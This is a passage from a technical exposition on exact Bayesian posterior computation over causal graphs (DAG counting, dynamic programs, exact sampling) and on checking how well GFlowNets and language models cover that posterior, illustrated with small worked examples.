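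Here $n_u$ is the number of earlier records with parent values $u$, and $n_{uv}$ is the number of those in which the variable had the value $v$. The local score is the product of these predictions over all records.

For example, suppose someone records on four days whether it rains (R), whether the pavement is wet (W) and whether a coin lands heads (C). The pavement is wet on the two rainy days and dry on the other two, and each pair of days has one head and one tail. Let $\alpha$ be 8, which amounts to one imaginary record for each combination of the three variables. Without parents, R starts with four imaginary days with rain and four without, and its score is $\frac48\times\frac59\times\frac4{10}\times\frac5{11}=0.0505$. With W as its parent, R has separate counts for days with wet pavement and days with dry pavement, and each starts with two imaginary days with rain and two without. Each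 pair of days contributes $\frac24\times\frac35=0.3$, so the score is 0.09, or 1.782 times as high.

The table gives every local score as a multiple of the same variable's score without parents. This rescaling multiplies every DAG's total score by the same constant, which cancels in the posterior.

| Variable | No parents | One parent | Both other variables as parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (R) | 1 | W: 1.782, C: 0.792 | 1.2375 |
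| Wet pavement (W) | 1 | R: 1.782, C: 0.792 | 1.2375 |
| Coin (C) | 1 | R: 0.792, W: 0.792 | 0.55 |

An irrelevant parent lowers the score because it splits the data into smaller groups with more constants to learn. The table also shows that equivalent DAGs get equal scores. In the graph where R points to W and both point to C, the product is $1 \times 1.782 \times 0.55 = 0.9801$. In the graph where C points to R and both point to W, it is $1 \times 0.792 \times 1.2375 = 0.9801$.

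### How many graphs there are

We can count the DAGs on $n$ variables using the fact that every DAG has at least one childless variable, meaning one with no outgoing arrows. Otherwise we could follow arrows forever, which in a finite graph would require a loop.

Choose $k$ variables that must be childless. The other $n-k$ variables can form any DAG among themselves, and each chosen variable can take any subset of them as parents, which gives $2^{k(n-k)}$ possibilities. Adding this up over all choices of a single childless variable counts a DAG with two childless variables twice. Subtracting the pairs and adding back the triples, and so on, corrects the total. This is the inclusion–exclusion principle, and it gives a recurrence that the mathematician Robert Robinson published in the 1970s:

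$$a_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{k+1}\binom{n}{k}2^{k(n-k)}a_{n-k},\qquad a_0=1$$

For two variables this is $2\times2\times1-1=3$, which covers the two single arrows and the graph with none. For three variables it is

$$3\times4\times3-3\times4\times1+1=36-12+1=25$$

We can check this by hand. One graph has no arrows, six have one arrow, twelve have two (six chains, three forks and three colliders) and six have all three pairs joined. Of these 25 graphs, fifteen have one childless variable, nine have two, and the empty graph has three. The first term is therefore $15+2\times9+3=36$, and the second subtracts $9+3=12$, one for each pair of childless variables in the same graph. The first term counts the empty graph three times and the second subtracts it three times, so the last term adds it back once, giving $36-12+1=25$.

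The number of DAGs on one to six variables is 1, 3, 25, 543, 29,281 and 3,781,503. There are about 1.1 billion on seven variables, roughly $4\times10^{18}$ on ten and $2\times10^{72}$ on twenty.

### Scoring every graph

When the list of DAGs is short enough, we can compute the posterior directly. For each DAG, we multiply the local scores together and then by the prior, and divide the result by its sum over all DAGs. In the rain example, the prior is uniform and cancels, and the 25 products of local scores add up to 26.987. The two graphs whose only arrow joins R and W each have a product of 1.782, so each has a posterior of 0.066. They are the most probable single graphs, but only by a small margin, because four days of data provide little evidence.

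The most probable equivalence class is a different one, the six fully joined graphs, which together have 0.218 of the posterior. The two graphs with only the rain–pavement arrow have 0.132. The fully joined class comes first because it has six members. If each of the 11 equivalence classes had the same prior, the fully joined class would fall to 0.083 and the rain–pavement class would rise to 0.151. Choosing between a uniform prior over graphs and one over classes is another form of the choice between counting spellings and counting functions. Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC*, acknowledge the case for a uniform prior over classes but prefer DAGs because they often learn from experiments, which can distinguish members of a class.

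Eaton and Murphy listed every DAG for a five-variable network and a six-variable set of heart-disease data and used the exact probability of each arrow to measure the error of several random samplers. He, Tian and Wu (2016), in *Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks of a Moderate Size by Efficient Sampling*, put the practical limit of such lists at six variables. A larger computer can handle seven, since storing one eight-byte number per graph takes about 9 gigabytes. Eight variables would take over 6 terabytes.

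### Replacing the counts with scores

Listing every DAG repeats a lot of work because many DAGs share the same local scores. On twenty variables there are about $2\times10^{72}$ DAGs but only about 10.5 million local scores, because each variable has $2^{19}$ possible parent sets. *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (Tian and He, 2009) computes the evidence directly from the local scores with a weighted version of the counting recurrence.

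It uses three tables. The first contains $B_j(Pa)$, the local score of variable $j$ with parent set $Pa$, multiplied by that parent set's contribution to the prior. The second gives, for each variable $j$ and each set $U$ of other variables, the total weight of all the parent sets it could draw from $U$:

$$A_j(U)=\sum_{Pa\subseteq U}B_j(Pa)$$

The third contains $H(S)$, the summed weight of all DAGs on the variables in $S$. It starts from $H(\varnothing)=1$ and grows one set at a time:

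$$H(S)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|T|+1}\,H(S\setminus T)\prod_{j\in T}A_j(S\setminus T)$$

The set $T$ contains the variables that must be childless. The other variables in $S$ can form any DAG, and the total weight of these DAGs is $H(S\setminus T)$. Each variable in $T$ takes its parents from $S\setminus T$. If every local score is 1, then $A_j(U)=2^{|U|}$ and the formula gives Robinson's count again. With the actual scores, the last entry $H(V)$, where $V$ is the set of all variables, is the evidence, up to the constants left out of the scores and the prior.

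For the rain example, the second table contains these sums, and those for W are the same as those for R with the two letters exchanged:

- $A_R(\varnothing)=1$, $A_R(W)=2.782$, $A_R(C)=1.792$ and $A_R(W,C)=4.8115$
- $A_C(\varnothing)=1$, $A_C(R)=A_C(W)=1.792$ and $A_C(R,W)=3.134$

Each single variable has $H=1$. For pairs, the recurrence gives

$$H(R,W)=2.782+2.782-1=4.564$$
$$H(R,C)=H(W,C)=1.792+1.792-1=2.584$$

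For all three variables, the terms with one childless variable are

$$2\times(2.584\times4.8115)+4.564\times3.134=39.169$$

The terms with two are

$$1.792^2+2\times(2.782\times1.792)=13.182$$

The term with three is 1. The total is $39.169-13.182+1=26.987$, the same as the sum over the 25 listed graphs.

On three variables this is hardly less work than the list. It saves work on larger problems because the number of steps grows only roughly as $3^n$. Each step involves a set $S$ and a subset $T$, and each variable has three options: in $T$, in $S$ but not in $T$, or outside $S$. For twenty variables that is about 3.5 billion combinations. The version above multiplies the work by a further factor of about $n/3$ because it recalculates the products for each $T$. Tian and He avoid this with a mirror-image recurrence over parentless variables, in which they get the product for a larger $T$ by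 multiplying the product for a smaller one by a single new factor.

The same calculation gives the probability of an arrow. To find the probability that R points to W, we set $B_W$ to zero for every parent set without R and repeat the run. The total falls from 26.987 to 10.194, so the probability is 0.378. The reverse arrow has the same probability, so the probability of an arrow in either direction is 0.755, up from 0.64 before the data. Tian and He combine the two recurrences to get the probabilities of all $n(n-1)$ possible arrows in about $n3^n$ steps, without repeating the run for each arrow.

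They tested this on tic-tac-toe data with ten variables, for which a list would contain about $10^{18}$ graphs. The program found the exact probability of every arrow in under two seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. A synthetic data set with twenty variables, each with at most four parents, took about six and a half hours.

The limit on parents is another size bound. On the tic-tac-toe data, a limit of one or two parents gave arrow probabilities that differed from those of the unrestricted calculation, while a limit of three gave almost the same ones. This result comes from a single data set, and Tian and He leave the general effect of the limit open.

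### Summing over orderings instead

An older and much faster method makes the childless-variable corrections unnecessary by putting the variables in order first. In *Exact Bayesian Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks*, Koivisto and Sood (2004) gave the first algorithm for exact arrow probabilities whose cost grows more slowly than the super-exponential number of graphs. In any ordering of the variables, each one may take parents only from those before it, so loops cannot occur. The sum over orderings also has a simple recurrence:

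$$L(S)=\sum_{i\in S}A_i(S\setminus\{i\})\,L(S\setminus\{i\}),\qquad L(\varnothing)=1$$

Every ordering of $S$ has exactly one last variable $i$, so there is no overlap to subtract. With $2^n$ sets and at most $n$ candidates for each, the method takes about $n2^n$ steps when the number of parents has a fixed limit. *Advances in Exact Bayesian Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (Koivisto, 2006) extended the method to all arrows at once, with the same growth in the number of steps, by combining a run from the front of the ordering with one from the back. Koivisto's program took about two minutes on the twenty-variable data that took Tian and He's program six and a half hours.

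The faster method computes a different posterior because it counts a DAG once for every ordering compatible with it, which gives more weight to graphs that fit many orderings. On three variables, the empty graph fits all six orderings and a chain fits only one. If every ordering and parent set has equal weight, the effective prior is $6/48$ for the empty graph and $1/48$ for a chain, while a uniform prior over DAGs gives each of them $1/25$.

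The table shows how this changes the posterior in the rain example. The last two columns give the total for all graphs of each type.

| Type of graph | Number of graphs | Orderings that fit each | Posterior, uniform prior | Posterior, order-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 6 | 0.037 | 0.116 |
| One arrow | 6 | 3 | 0.249 | 0.389 |
| Fork | 3 | 2 | 0.128 | 0.133 |
| Collider | 3 | 2 | 0.112 | 0.117 |
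| Chain | 6 | 1 | 0.256 | 0.133 |
| All pairs joined | 6 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.113 |

Suppose a generator trained under the uniform prior has learned its posterior perfectly. Its total variation distance from the order-based posterior (half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, so 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no outcome) is 0.23. The generator would seem to propose far too many chains and too few graphs with little structure, but all of that error comes from the mismatch between the priors.

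More data does not always remove the discrepancy. As Eaton and Murphy point out, the members of an equivalence class have the same likelihood, so the prior determines how the posterior is divided among them, however large the sample is. If the true graph is a chain, with unlimited data the uniform prior leads to a posterior of 1/3 for each of the two chains and the fork in its class. The order-based prior leads to 1/2 for the fork and 1/4 for each chain. The distance between the two posteriors then settles at 1/6, and the perfect generator would still seem to fail.

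The form of the order-based prior also matters. Eaton and Murphy computed several versions for all 29,281 DAGs on five variables and measured each version's Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.56 for the version with equal weight on every parent set and 2.82 for Koivisto's usual version, which gives each number of parents equal prior probability. Tian and He also found that the two methods disagreed on some arrows in the tic-tac-toe data and on many in the twenty-variable data.

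An obvious correction is to divide each graph's weight by the number of orderings that fit it. Counting the orderings is easy for a small graph, but no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large one. *Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks by Sampling Partial Orders* (Niinimäki, Parviainen and Koivisto, 2016) gives a counting method that is fast enough in practice for graphs of moderate size, and uses the counts to reweight sampled graphs. Viinikka and Koivisto object that the reweighted samples still come from a distribution that may be far from the right one, in which case a few heavily weighted graphs can dominate the estimate.

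The order-based posterior is a good reference for a generator trained under the same prior. Neither prior is neutral. Nikzad and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over DAGs puts almost all its weight on dense graphs, because there are so many of them. They also use a sparse prior that divides a graph's weight by $n$ for each arrow. Tian and He's recurrence can handle this prior, because the penalty splits into one factor per variable and can be included in the first table.

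### What the tables give without a list

Once the recurrence has produced the evidence $H(V)$, computing the exact posterior of any DAG takes only $n$ lookups. We multiply the DAG's local scores and prior factors and divide by $H(V)$. In the rain example, the chain W → R → C has the product $1.782\times0.792=1.411$ and a posterior of 0.052. Adding up the posteriors of all the distinct graphs that a generator has proposed gives the share of the posterior they cover. One minus this sum is the omitted share $m$ in the earlier formula for the scorer's error, so we can compute $m$ without listing the omitted graphs.

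If the prior and the score are the same for every member of an equivalence class, the probability of the class is the probability of one member multiplied by the number of members. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) shows how to count the members efficiently and how to draw one at random, which takes a fraction of a second even for large graphs.

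The tables do not give a ranked list of DAGs, so a reader cannot immediately see which graphs a generator has missed. They also do not directly give probabilities for indirect causes, such as the probability that some path of arrows leads from R to C. Such a path can pass through any of the other variables, whereas a single arrow depends only on one variable's parents. The path's probability cannot be computed from the arrow probabilities alone, because arrows are generally not independent.

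*Algorithms for Exact Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (Parviainen, 2012) presents a separate dynamic program for the exact probability that one variable is an ancestor of another. The program relies on the order-based prior, and He and colleagues say it can handle fewer than twenty variables because its memory use grows as $3^n$. For questions about longer paths, such as whether a path from one variable to another passes through a third, He and colleagues knew of no dynamic program and used sampling.

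### Drawing exact samples

An exact sampler draws each DAG with its posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, the usual random samplers for graphs, approach the posterior gradually by changing one graph into another, and there is generally no way to be sure they have run long enough. With independent exact samples, the only error comes from chance. For example, the share of 10,000 samples that contain a given path has a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

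Exact samples also help find graphs that a generator leaves out. If the generator's proposals omit a share $m$ of the posterior, each exact sample has probability $m$ of being one of the missing graphs. If none of 300 samples is a missing graph, $m$ is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

Sampling is easy in the order-based method. He et al. draw an ordering from the $L$ table, then sample each variable's parents from the variables before it. In the rain example, the coin comes last with probability 0.336, which is its term in the sum for $L(V)$ divided by the whole sum. The method orders the other two variables in the same way. This was the first efficient way to draw DAGs from the exact order-based posterior, and it works for up to about 25 variables.

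The same trick fails for the recurrence over childless variables because some of its terms are negative and cannot serve as probabilities. One solution is to divide each DAG into layers. The first layer contains all the parentless variables, the second contains those that become parentless once we remove the first, and so on. Every DAG has exactly one division into layers, so a sum over layers needs no subtraction. Viinikka and Koivisto use a recurrence of this kind and work back through its tables to draw random layers and the parents that fit them.

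*Exact Sampling of Directed Acyclic Graphs from Modular Distributions* (Talvitie, Vuoksenmaa and Koivisto, 2020) gives an exact sampler for any posterior that factors by variable, including one with a uniform prior. It takes roughly $3^n$ preparation steps and $2^n$ steps per sample. When the weight of a parent set depends only on its size, these fall to about $n^3$ and $n^2$. That case includes drawing DAGs uniformly at random, which is useful for making test problems. *Uniform random generation of large acyclic digraphs* (Kuipers and Moffa, 2012) had earlier described how to do this exactly from the counting recurrence.

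Harviainen and Koivisto (2024), in *Faster Perfect Sampling of Bayesian Network Structures*, reduced the expected time for an exact posterior sample to about $2.829^n$. Their algorithm solves two smaller sampling problems, combines the results and rejects some of the combinations so that the rest have the right probabilities. At twenty variables, going from $3^n$ to $2.829^n$ reduces the time by only a factor of three. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over earlier programs, so most of the practical gain must come from something other than the improved bound.

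### How far exact calculation reaches

Memory is often the first obstacle. The table of sums $A_j(U)$ has $n2^{n-1}$ entries. At eight bytes each, they take about 84 megabytes for 20 variables, 3.4 gigabytes for 25 and 129 gigabytes for 30. Parviainen gives similar figures for the related problem of finding the single best graph. A program that kept part of its results on disk ran for only about ten hours on 29 variables but needed almost 100 gigabytes, and it needed almost 800 gigabytes for 32 variables.

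Time matters just as much for Tian and He's method. They estimated that their program would need a few months to compute all the arrow probabilities for 25 variables. Computing the evidence alone takes much less time. At a billion steps per second, $3^{25}$ steps take about 14 minutes and $3^{30}$ about 57 hours, although real programs spend extra time fetching numbers from memory. Nikzad and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at about twenty variables.

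A much faster algorithm for all cases is unlikely. Harviainen and Koivisto (2023), in *Revisiting Bayesian Network Learning with Small Vertex Cover*, proved that computing the weighted sum over DAGs is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They turn a formula into local scores so that each assignment of true and false to its variables corresponds to a group of DAGs. An assignment that satisfies the formula adds 1 to the total weight, and any other adds a multiple of a large number. The remainder after dividing the total by that number is the count of solutions. The problem is still #P-hard when each node in the DAG may have at most two parents.

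That proof does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. *Quantum Speedups for Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Harviainen, Rychkova and Koivisto, 2025) did rely on the strong form of the hypothesis to argue that no conventional algorithm could find the single best DAG in fewer than roughly $2^n$ steps. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and therefore its strong form, with a machine-checked proof in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The argument about DAGs therefore no longer holds, although the refutation does not itself provide a faster algorithm for finding the best one.

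*Fast Multi-Subset Transform and Weighted Sums over Acyclic Digraphs* (Koivisto and Röyskö, 2020) reduces the growth in computing time for the sum itself from $3^n$ to $2.985^n$ by turning part of it into matrix multiplication. At twenty variables, this saves about 10% of the time before any overheads.

These sizes are large enough to test learned graph samplers, as Deleu does with GFlowNets, and are a middle step between complete lists and open-ended problems. But the calculation assumes that every record is complete and that the DAG contains all the relevant variables. If an unrecorded variable influences both rain and the coin, no graph on R, W and C represents that cause, and the exact posterior will divide its probability among graphs that leave it out. Approximate samplers can handle much larger networks. Nikzad and colleagues ran theirs on one with 441 variables, where no exact posterior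 is available for comparison.

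## Reading off the probability a generator gives each theory

The check compares the exact posterior with the probability that the generator gives each theory. The generator's probability is rarely available directly. A graph sampler assigns probabilities to single steps in building a graph, and a language model assigns them to single pieces of text. Either can usually produce the same theory in many ways, so the theory's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those ways.

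### Building a graph one arrow at a time

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of random choices. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version for causal graphs called DAG-GFlowNet. Its states are DAGs, and it starts from the graph with no arrows. At each state it either adds an arrow or takes the stop action, which outputs the current graph. It cannot add an arrow that is already there or one that would form a loop. A neural network takes the current graph as input and gives a probability for each available action.

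Every graph $G$ has a reward, $R(G)=P(G)\,P(D\mid G)$, the prior times the likelihood. Training aims for a sampler that outputs each graph with probability proportional to its reward. Those probabilities are the posterior, and training does not require the evidence, $P(D)$.

The method gets its name from a comparison with water in pipes. Water enters at the empty graph and flows along one pipe for each possible addition of an arrow. At every graph, an amount equal to the reward drains out through the stop action and the rest flows on to larger graphs. For every graph $G'$ except the empty one, this gives the balance condition

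$$\sum_{G}F(G\to G')=R(G')+\sum_{G''}F(G'\to G'')$$

The left side is the flow into $G'$ from graphs with one arrow fewer, and the last sum is the flow out to graphs with one arrow more. If the generator samples each action in proportion to its flow, it outputs $G$ with probability $R(G)/Z$. $Z$ is the total flow, which equals the sum of all the rewards and is therefore the evidence.

In the rain example with only two variables, rain (R) and wet pavement (W), the rewards relative to the empty graph are 1 for no arrow and 1.782 for an arrow in either direction, so $Z$ is 4.564. A balanced generator stops immediately with probability 0.22 and adds each of the two arrows with probability 0.39. After adding an arrow, it has to stop, because the opposite arrow would form a loop.

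Larger problems have too many pipes to solve for by hand, so the network learns from sampled construction paths. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, describe a condition called trajectory balance that applies to whole paths. A graph with $K$ arrows has $K!$ construction paths, because any subset of a DAG's arrows is also a DAG and the arrows can therefore go in any order. If all orders are to be equally likely, the condition for each path is

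$$Z\,P(\text{path})=\frac{R(G)}{K!}$$

Summing both sides of the equation over the $K!$ paths to $G$ gives $R(G)$ on the right, so the total probability of $G$ is $R(G)/Z$, as required. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the equation's two sides, and $Z$ is also learned.

DAG-GFlowNet originally used a more local condition, for two graphs that differ by a single arrow. If $G'$ is the larger graph and has $K'$ arrows, the condition is

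$$\frac{R(G')\,P(\text{stop}\mid G)}{K'}=R(G)\,P(G'\mid G)\,P(\text{stop}\mid G')$$

Only the ratio of the two rewards matters here. When scores factor by variable, computing this ratio requires only two local scores, both for the variable that gained a parent.

### Pushing one unit of flow

After training, the balance conditions hold only approximately, so $R(G)/Z$ is no longer the generator's real probability for $G$. Whitammer and colleagues compute the real probability, which we can call $Q(G)$, from the network's own step probabilities. Deleu gives the same algorithm in the thesis and proves it correct. It sends one unit of flow into the empty graph and works through the graphs in order of their number of arrows:

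$$F(\varnothing)=1,\qquad F(G')=\sum_{G}F(G)\,P(G'\mid G),\qquad Q(G)=F(G)\,P(\text{stop}\mid G)$$

Here $F(G)$ is the probability that the generator passes through $G$ at some point, and $Q(G)$ is the probability that it stops there.

Suppose a badly trained generator on R and W stops at the empty graph with probability 0.36, adds R → W with probability 0.64, and adds W → R only once in a million runs. The algorithm starts with $F(\varnothing)=1$ and gives $Q(\varnothing)=0.36$. It then passes 0.64 to the graph R → W and 0.000001 to W → R. Stopping is the only option at both graphs, so these are their final probabilities. The exact posterior probabilities are 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39, so the total variation distance is 0.39.

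With two variables, each graph has only one path. The sum starts to matter when we add the coin (C). The chain W → R → C has an exact posterior of 0.052, and a perfectly balanced generator can build it in two orders:

- W → R first: $0.204\times0.158\times0.812=0.026$
- R → C first: $0.140\times0.230\times0.812=0.026$

The three factors are the probabilities of the first arrow, the second arrow and stopping. Counting only one path would give half the probability that the generator assigns to the chain. For a graph with ten arrows, it would understate the probability by a factor of about 3.6 million.

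The amount of computation the algorithm needs is proportional to the number of states plus the number of actions. Counting only the actions that add an arrow, there are 48 for three variables, 176,320 for five and about 33 million for six, which is still manageable. For seven variables there are about 14 billion, and Deleu considers the method impractical from there on. The generator's distribution is therefore harder to compute than the exact posterior, which can be computed for up to about twenty variables. The recurrences for the posterior rely on scores that factor by variable, but a neural network's step probabilities can depend on the whole graph.

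Finding $Q$ for a single graph is often much cheaper, because only the subsets of its arrows can lie on a path to it. A graph with 20 arrows has about a million such subsets, compared with $2.4\times10^{18}$ construction orders. For graphs with many more arrows, Deleu estimates the sum from $M$ random orders, which come from removing the arrows one at a time at random:

$$Q(G)\approx\frac{K!}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(\text{path}_m)$$

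This is correct on average, but a few orders may account for most of the sum, and the sample can easily miss them. Deleu reduces the error by first searching for high-probability orders, adding those up exactly, and sampling only from the rest. The estimate still becomes less reliable as the graphs get larger.

### Weighting graphs by their number of paths

Leaving the factor $1/K!$ out of trajectory balance changes the distribution, as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning shows. This method trains a program to choose actions that earn a high reward, with a bonus for keeping its choices random. If the reward for finishing at $G$ is $\log R(G)$, the best strategy gives every path to $G$ a probability proportional to $R(G)$, so a graph with $n(G)$ paths has a total probability proportional to $n(G)R(G)$. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) credits this observation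 to the 2021 paper that introduced GFlowNets.

In the three-variable rain example, the bias favours graphs with more arrows.

| Arrows | Number of graphs | Orders for each | Exact posterior, all graphs | Share when every path counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.218 | 0.506 |

The fully joined graphs' share of the probability rises from about a fifth to half, although nothing in the data favours them. The total variation distance is 0.29, even for a program that has learned its task perfectly.

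Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, show the same effect with three molecules, where the one with two assembly orders gets twice its proper weight. They also prove that splitting each object's reward among its paths, in any proportions that add up to one, removes the effect. For DAGs with equally likely orders, this means replacing $R(G)$ with $R(G)/K!$ for each path. With this correction, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same target as a GFlowNet.

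### Why a small training loss is not enough

A generator can nearly satisfy the balance conditions on average over its own samples and still miss part of the posterior, so checking those conditions can't replace these calculations. The badly trained generator on R and W is an example. If its learned $Z$ is 2.782, trajectory balance holds almost exactly for the two graphs it normally produces, since $2.782\times0.36$ is about 1 and $2.782\times0.64$ is about 1.78. The path to W → R violates the condition badly, but if the generator trains only on its own samples, that path comes up once in a million times, and the average squared log ratio is about 0.0002. The generator has learned the posterior renormalised over the other two graphs.

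Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, give a bound that includes this effect. If $P$ is the exact posterior and $L$ is half the average squared log ratio on the training samples, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le c\sqrt{2\,C\,L}$$

The left side adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. For trajectory balance, $c$ is at most 2. The important factor is $C$, the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of the total disagreement between the generator and the target to its share of the training samples. In the example, $C$ is about 500,000, so even a loss $L$ of 0.00009 only guarantees that the left side is below 7.4. Its actual value is 5.2. If training never visits a path on which the generator and the target disagree, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

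Training on a wider range of paths than the generator would choose helps with this. Whitammer and colleagues widen the range by making the sampler explore, for example by lowering its probability of stopping early. Deleu's thesis describes another failure, which affects the local condition used by DAG-GFlowNet. Each side of that condition contains a stop probability, and the two can shrink towards zero together while the equation still nearly holds. The generator then keeps adding arrows until no more fit. The fully joined graphs, where stopping is the only option, should prevent this, but they rarely appear in the training data. To solve this, Deleu held one of the two stop probabilities fixed for a while during training.

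In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) found that the same amount of misdirected flow can do more damage near the start of construction, where more of the final objects can still be reached. An average over steps gives early and late errors equal weight. The researchers also proved that a common type of graph neural network cannot represent the right step probabilities for some targets, so some imbalance can remain no matter how long training runs.

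### Many wordings of one theory

A language model writes from left to right, so each string of text has only one construction path. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model generates one at a time. A theory, however, corresponds to many strings. Besides "x AND y" and "y AND x", a model can write "the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1". Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and different reasoning can lead to the same theory. The probability of theory $\tau$ is therefore

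$$Q(\tau)=\sum_{z}P(z)\sum_{w\in W(\tau)}P(w\mid z)$$

where $z$ runs over all the reasoning the model might write and $W(\tau)$ contains every wording of $\tau$. There are far too many terms to add up, even if the theory language has only a handful of theories.

The alternative is to sample the model $N$ times with the same prompt and settings, convert each final answer to its canonical form, and count how often each theory appears. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats language models as samplers over sets of hypotheses that a program can list completely, such as causal graphs and Boolean models of gene interactions. For the Boolean functions, the conversion can be done by computing the output for all four combinations of inputs. Answers that do not describe any theory in the language should stay in the total. Dropping them gives the probability of each theory among valid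 answers, which can look good even when the model seldom gives a valid answer.

If the model gives a theory probability $\varepsilon$ and the runs are independent, the observed fraction has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{N}}$$

In 1,000 runs, a theory of probability 0.01 will turn up about ten times, with a standard error of about three. A theory of probability 0.001 will turn up about once, with a standard error of about one. For a theory of probability $\varepsilon$, reducing the standard error of the estimated probability to a tenth of $\varepsilon$ takes about $100/\varepsilon$ runs, or 100,000 for the rarer theory.

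If a theory never turns up in $N$ answers, its estimated probability is zero, though its true probability $\varepsilon$ may be positive. The chance of missing it in every answer is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which falls to about 5% when $\varepsilon$ is $3/N$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. So if a theory is absent from 1,000 answers, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.003.

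That bound applies to a theory, or a group of theories, chosen before looking at the answers. It does not limit the total probability of all the theories that did not appear. If a model spread its answers evenly over 10,000 theories, 1,000 runs would miss at least 9,000 of them. Together the missed theories would have at least 90% of the total probability, although the probability of each one would be well below the bound.

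### Independent draws and lists

These formulas assume that each run starts afresh. If the prompt includes the model's first answer and asks for a different one, the second answer comes from a distribution that depends on the first. In a single reply that lists ten hypotheses, each hypothesis likewise depends on the ones before it, so counts from the list don't estimate $Q$.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 to the four functions that fit the Boolean observation. A hundred independent runs would miss the least likely function 37% of the time. If the model instead gave its answers in one conversation, with no repeats or invalid answers, it would name all four functions in four answers. Each would then have a count of one, and reading the counts as probabilities would make the functions look equally likely. Only the first answer in each conversation is a draw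 from the original distribution.

Listing is still a reasonable way to use a generator. If a scorer computes the prior and likelihood itself, a theory only has to appear on the list once. Frequencies matter when a system treats the proposals as samples from the posterior and weights them equally. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, so a test should use the same procedure as the system that will rely on the generator.

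### Starting from the posterior's theories

Checking only the theories that a generator produces can make it look much better than it is. On problems too large for the full flow calculation, Deleu compares $\log Q(G)$ with $\log R(G)$ for graphs drawn from the GFlowNet. For a perfect sampler, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. Deleu warns that this check is biased because the graphs come mostly from regions where the sampler puts its probability. The badly trained generator on R and W would pass the check because 0.36 and 0.64 have the same ratio as the rewards 1 and 1.782, which gives a slope of 1.

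Knowing the exact evidence makes this check more informative. The generator gives each of the two graphs it normally produces 1.64 times its exact posterior probability, which implies that it leaves out 39% of the posterior. The missing graph still cannot be identified from its samples.

To check whether the generator gives too little probability to likely graphs, we can draw graphs from the exact posterior and compute the generator's probability for each. In the example, 39% of the draws would be W → R, and the flow calculation would show that the generator's probability for it is one in a million. A handful of draws would be enough to find the gap. If we sampled from the generator instead, it would need about a million runs to produce W → R, and its absence from 1,000 runs would show only that its probability was probably below 0.003.

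Whitammer and colleagues similarly compare a molecule sampler's log probabilities with log rewards on a held-out set. Sampling from the exact posterior has the further advantage that theories appear in proportion to their posterior probability, so the fraction of draws to which the generator gives almost no probability estimates the omitted share $m$.

If a language model exposes its token probabilities, we can take a theory from the posterior, write it in its canonical form and compute the probability that the model gives exactly that text as its answer. If the model reasons first, we average this probability over many samples of its reasoning. This method can detect probabilities far too small to show up in counts, but it covers only one wording. A model that always writes "y AND x" may give "x AND y" a very low probability even though it generates the theory. When the probability is low,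 we should therefore check other wordings and the sampled answers before concluding that the theory is missing. If the model does not expose token probabilities, we can only check whether each posterior draw appears among the sampled answers, and the $3/N$ bound limits what we can conclude from a draw's absence.

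## Measures of coverage and what each one misses

We can compare the exact posterior $P$ with the generator's probabilities $Q$ in several ways, and the results can disagree widely. For example, suppose the only observation in the Boolean language is that the output is 1 if both inputs are 1. The exact posterior (with every spelling counted) is then 7/18 for x, 7/18 for y, 1/9 for x AND y and 1/9 for x OR y. Suppose a generator proposes these functions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Every proposal fits the observation, so the generator would pass a check of validity alone, even though it never proposes x OR y.

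The table scores this generator twice. The last column adds two observations, $f(1,0)=1$ and $f(0,1)=1$, where $f(1,0)$ is the output when x is 1 and y is 0. That column assumes the generator's probabilities don't change.

| Measure | Perfect match | One observation | Three observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are valid | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior mass reached | 1 | 0.889 | 0 |
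| Share of admissible functions within reach | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.122 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, in nats | 0 | 0.126 | infinite |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, in nats | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.042 | 0.693 |

### Posterior mass reached

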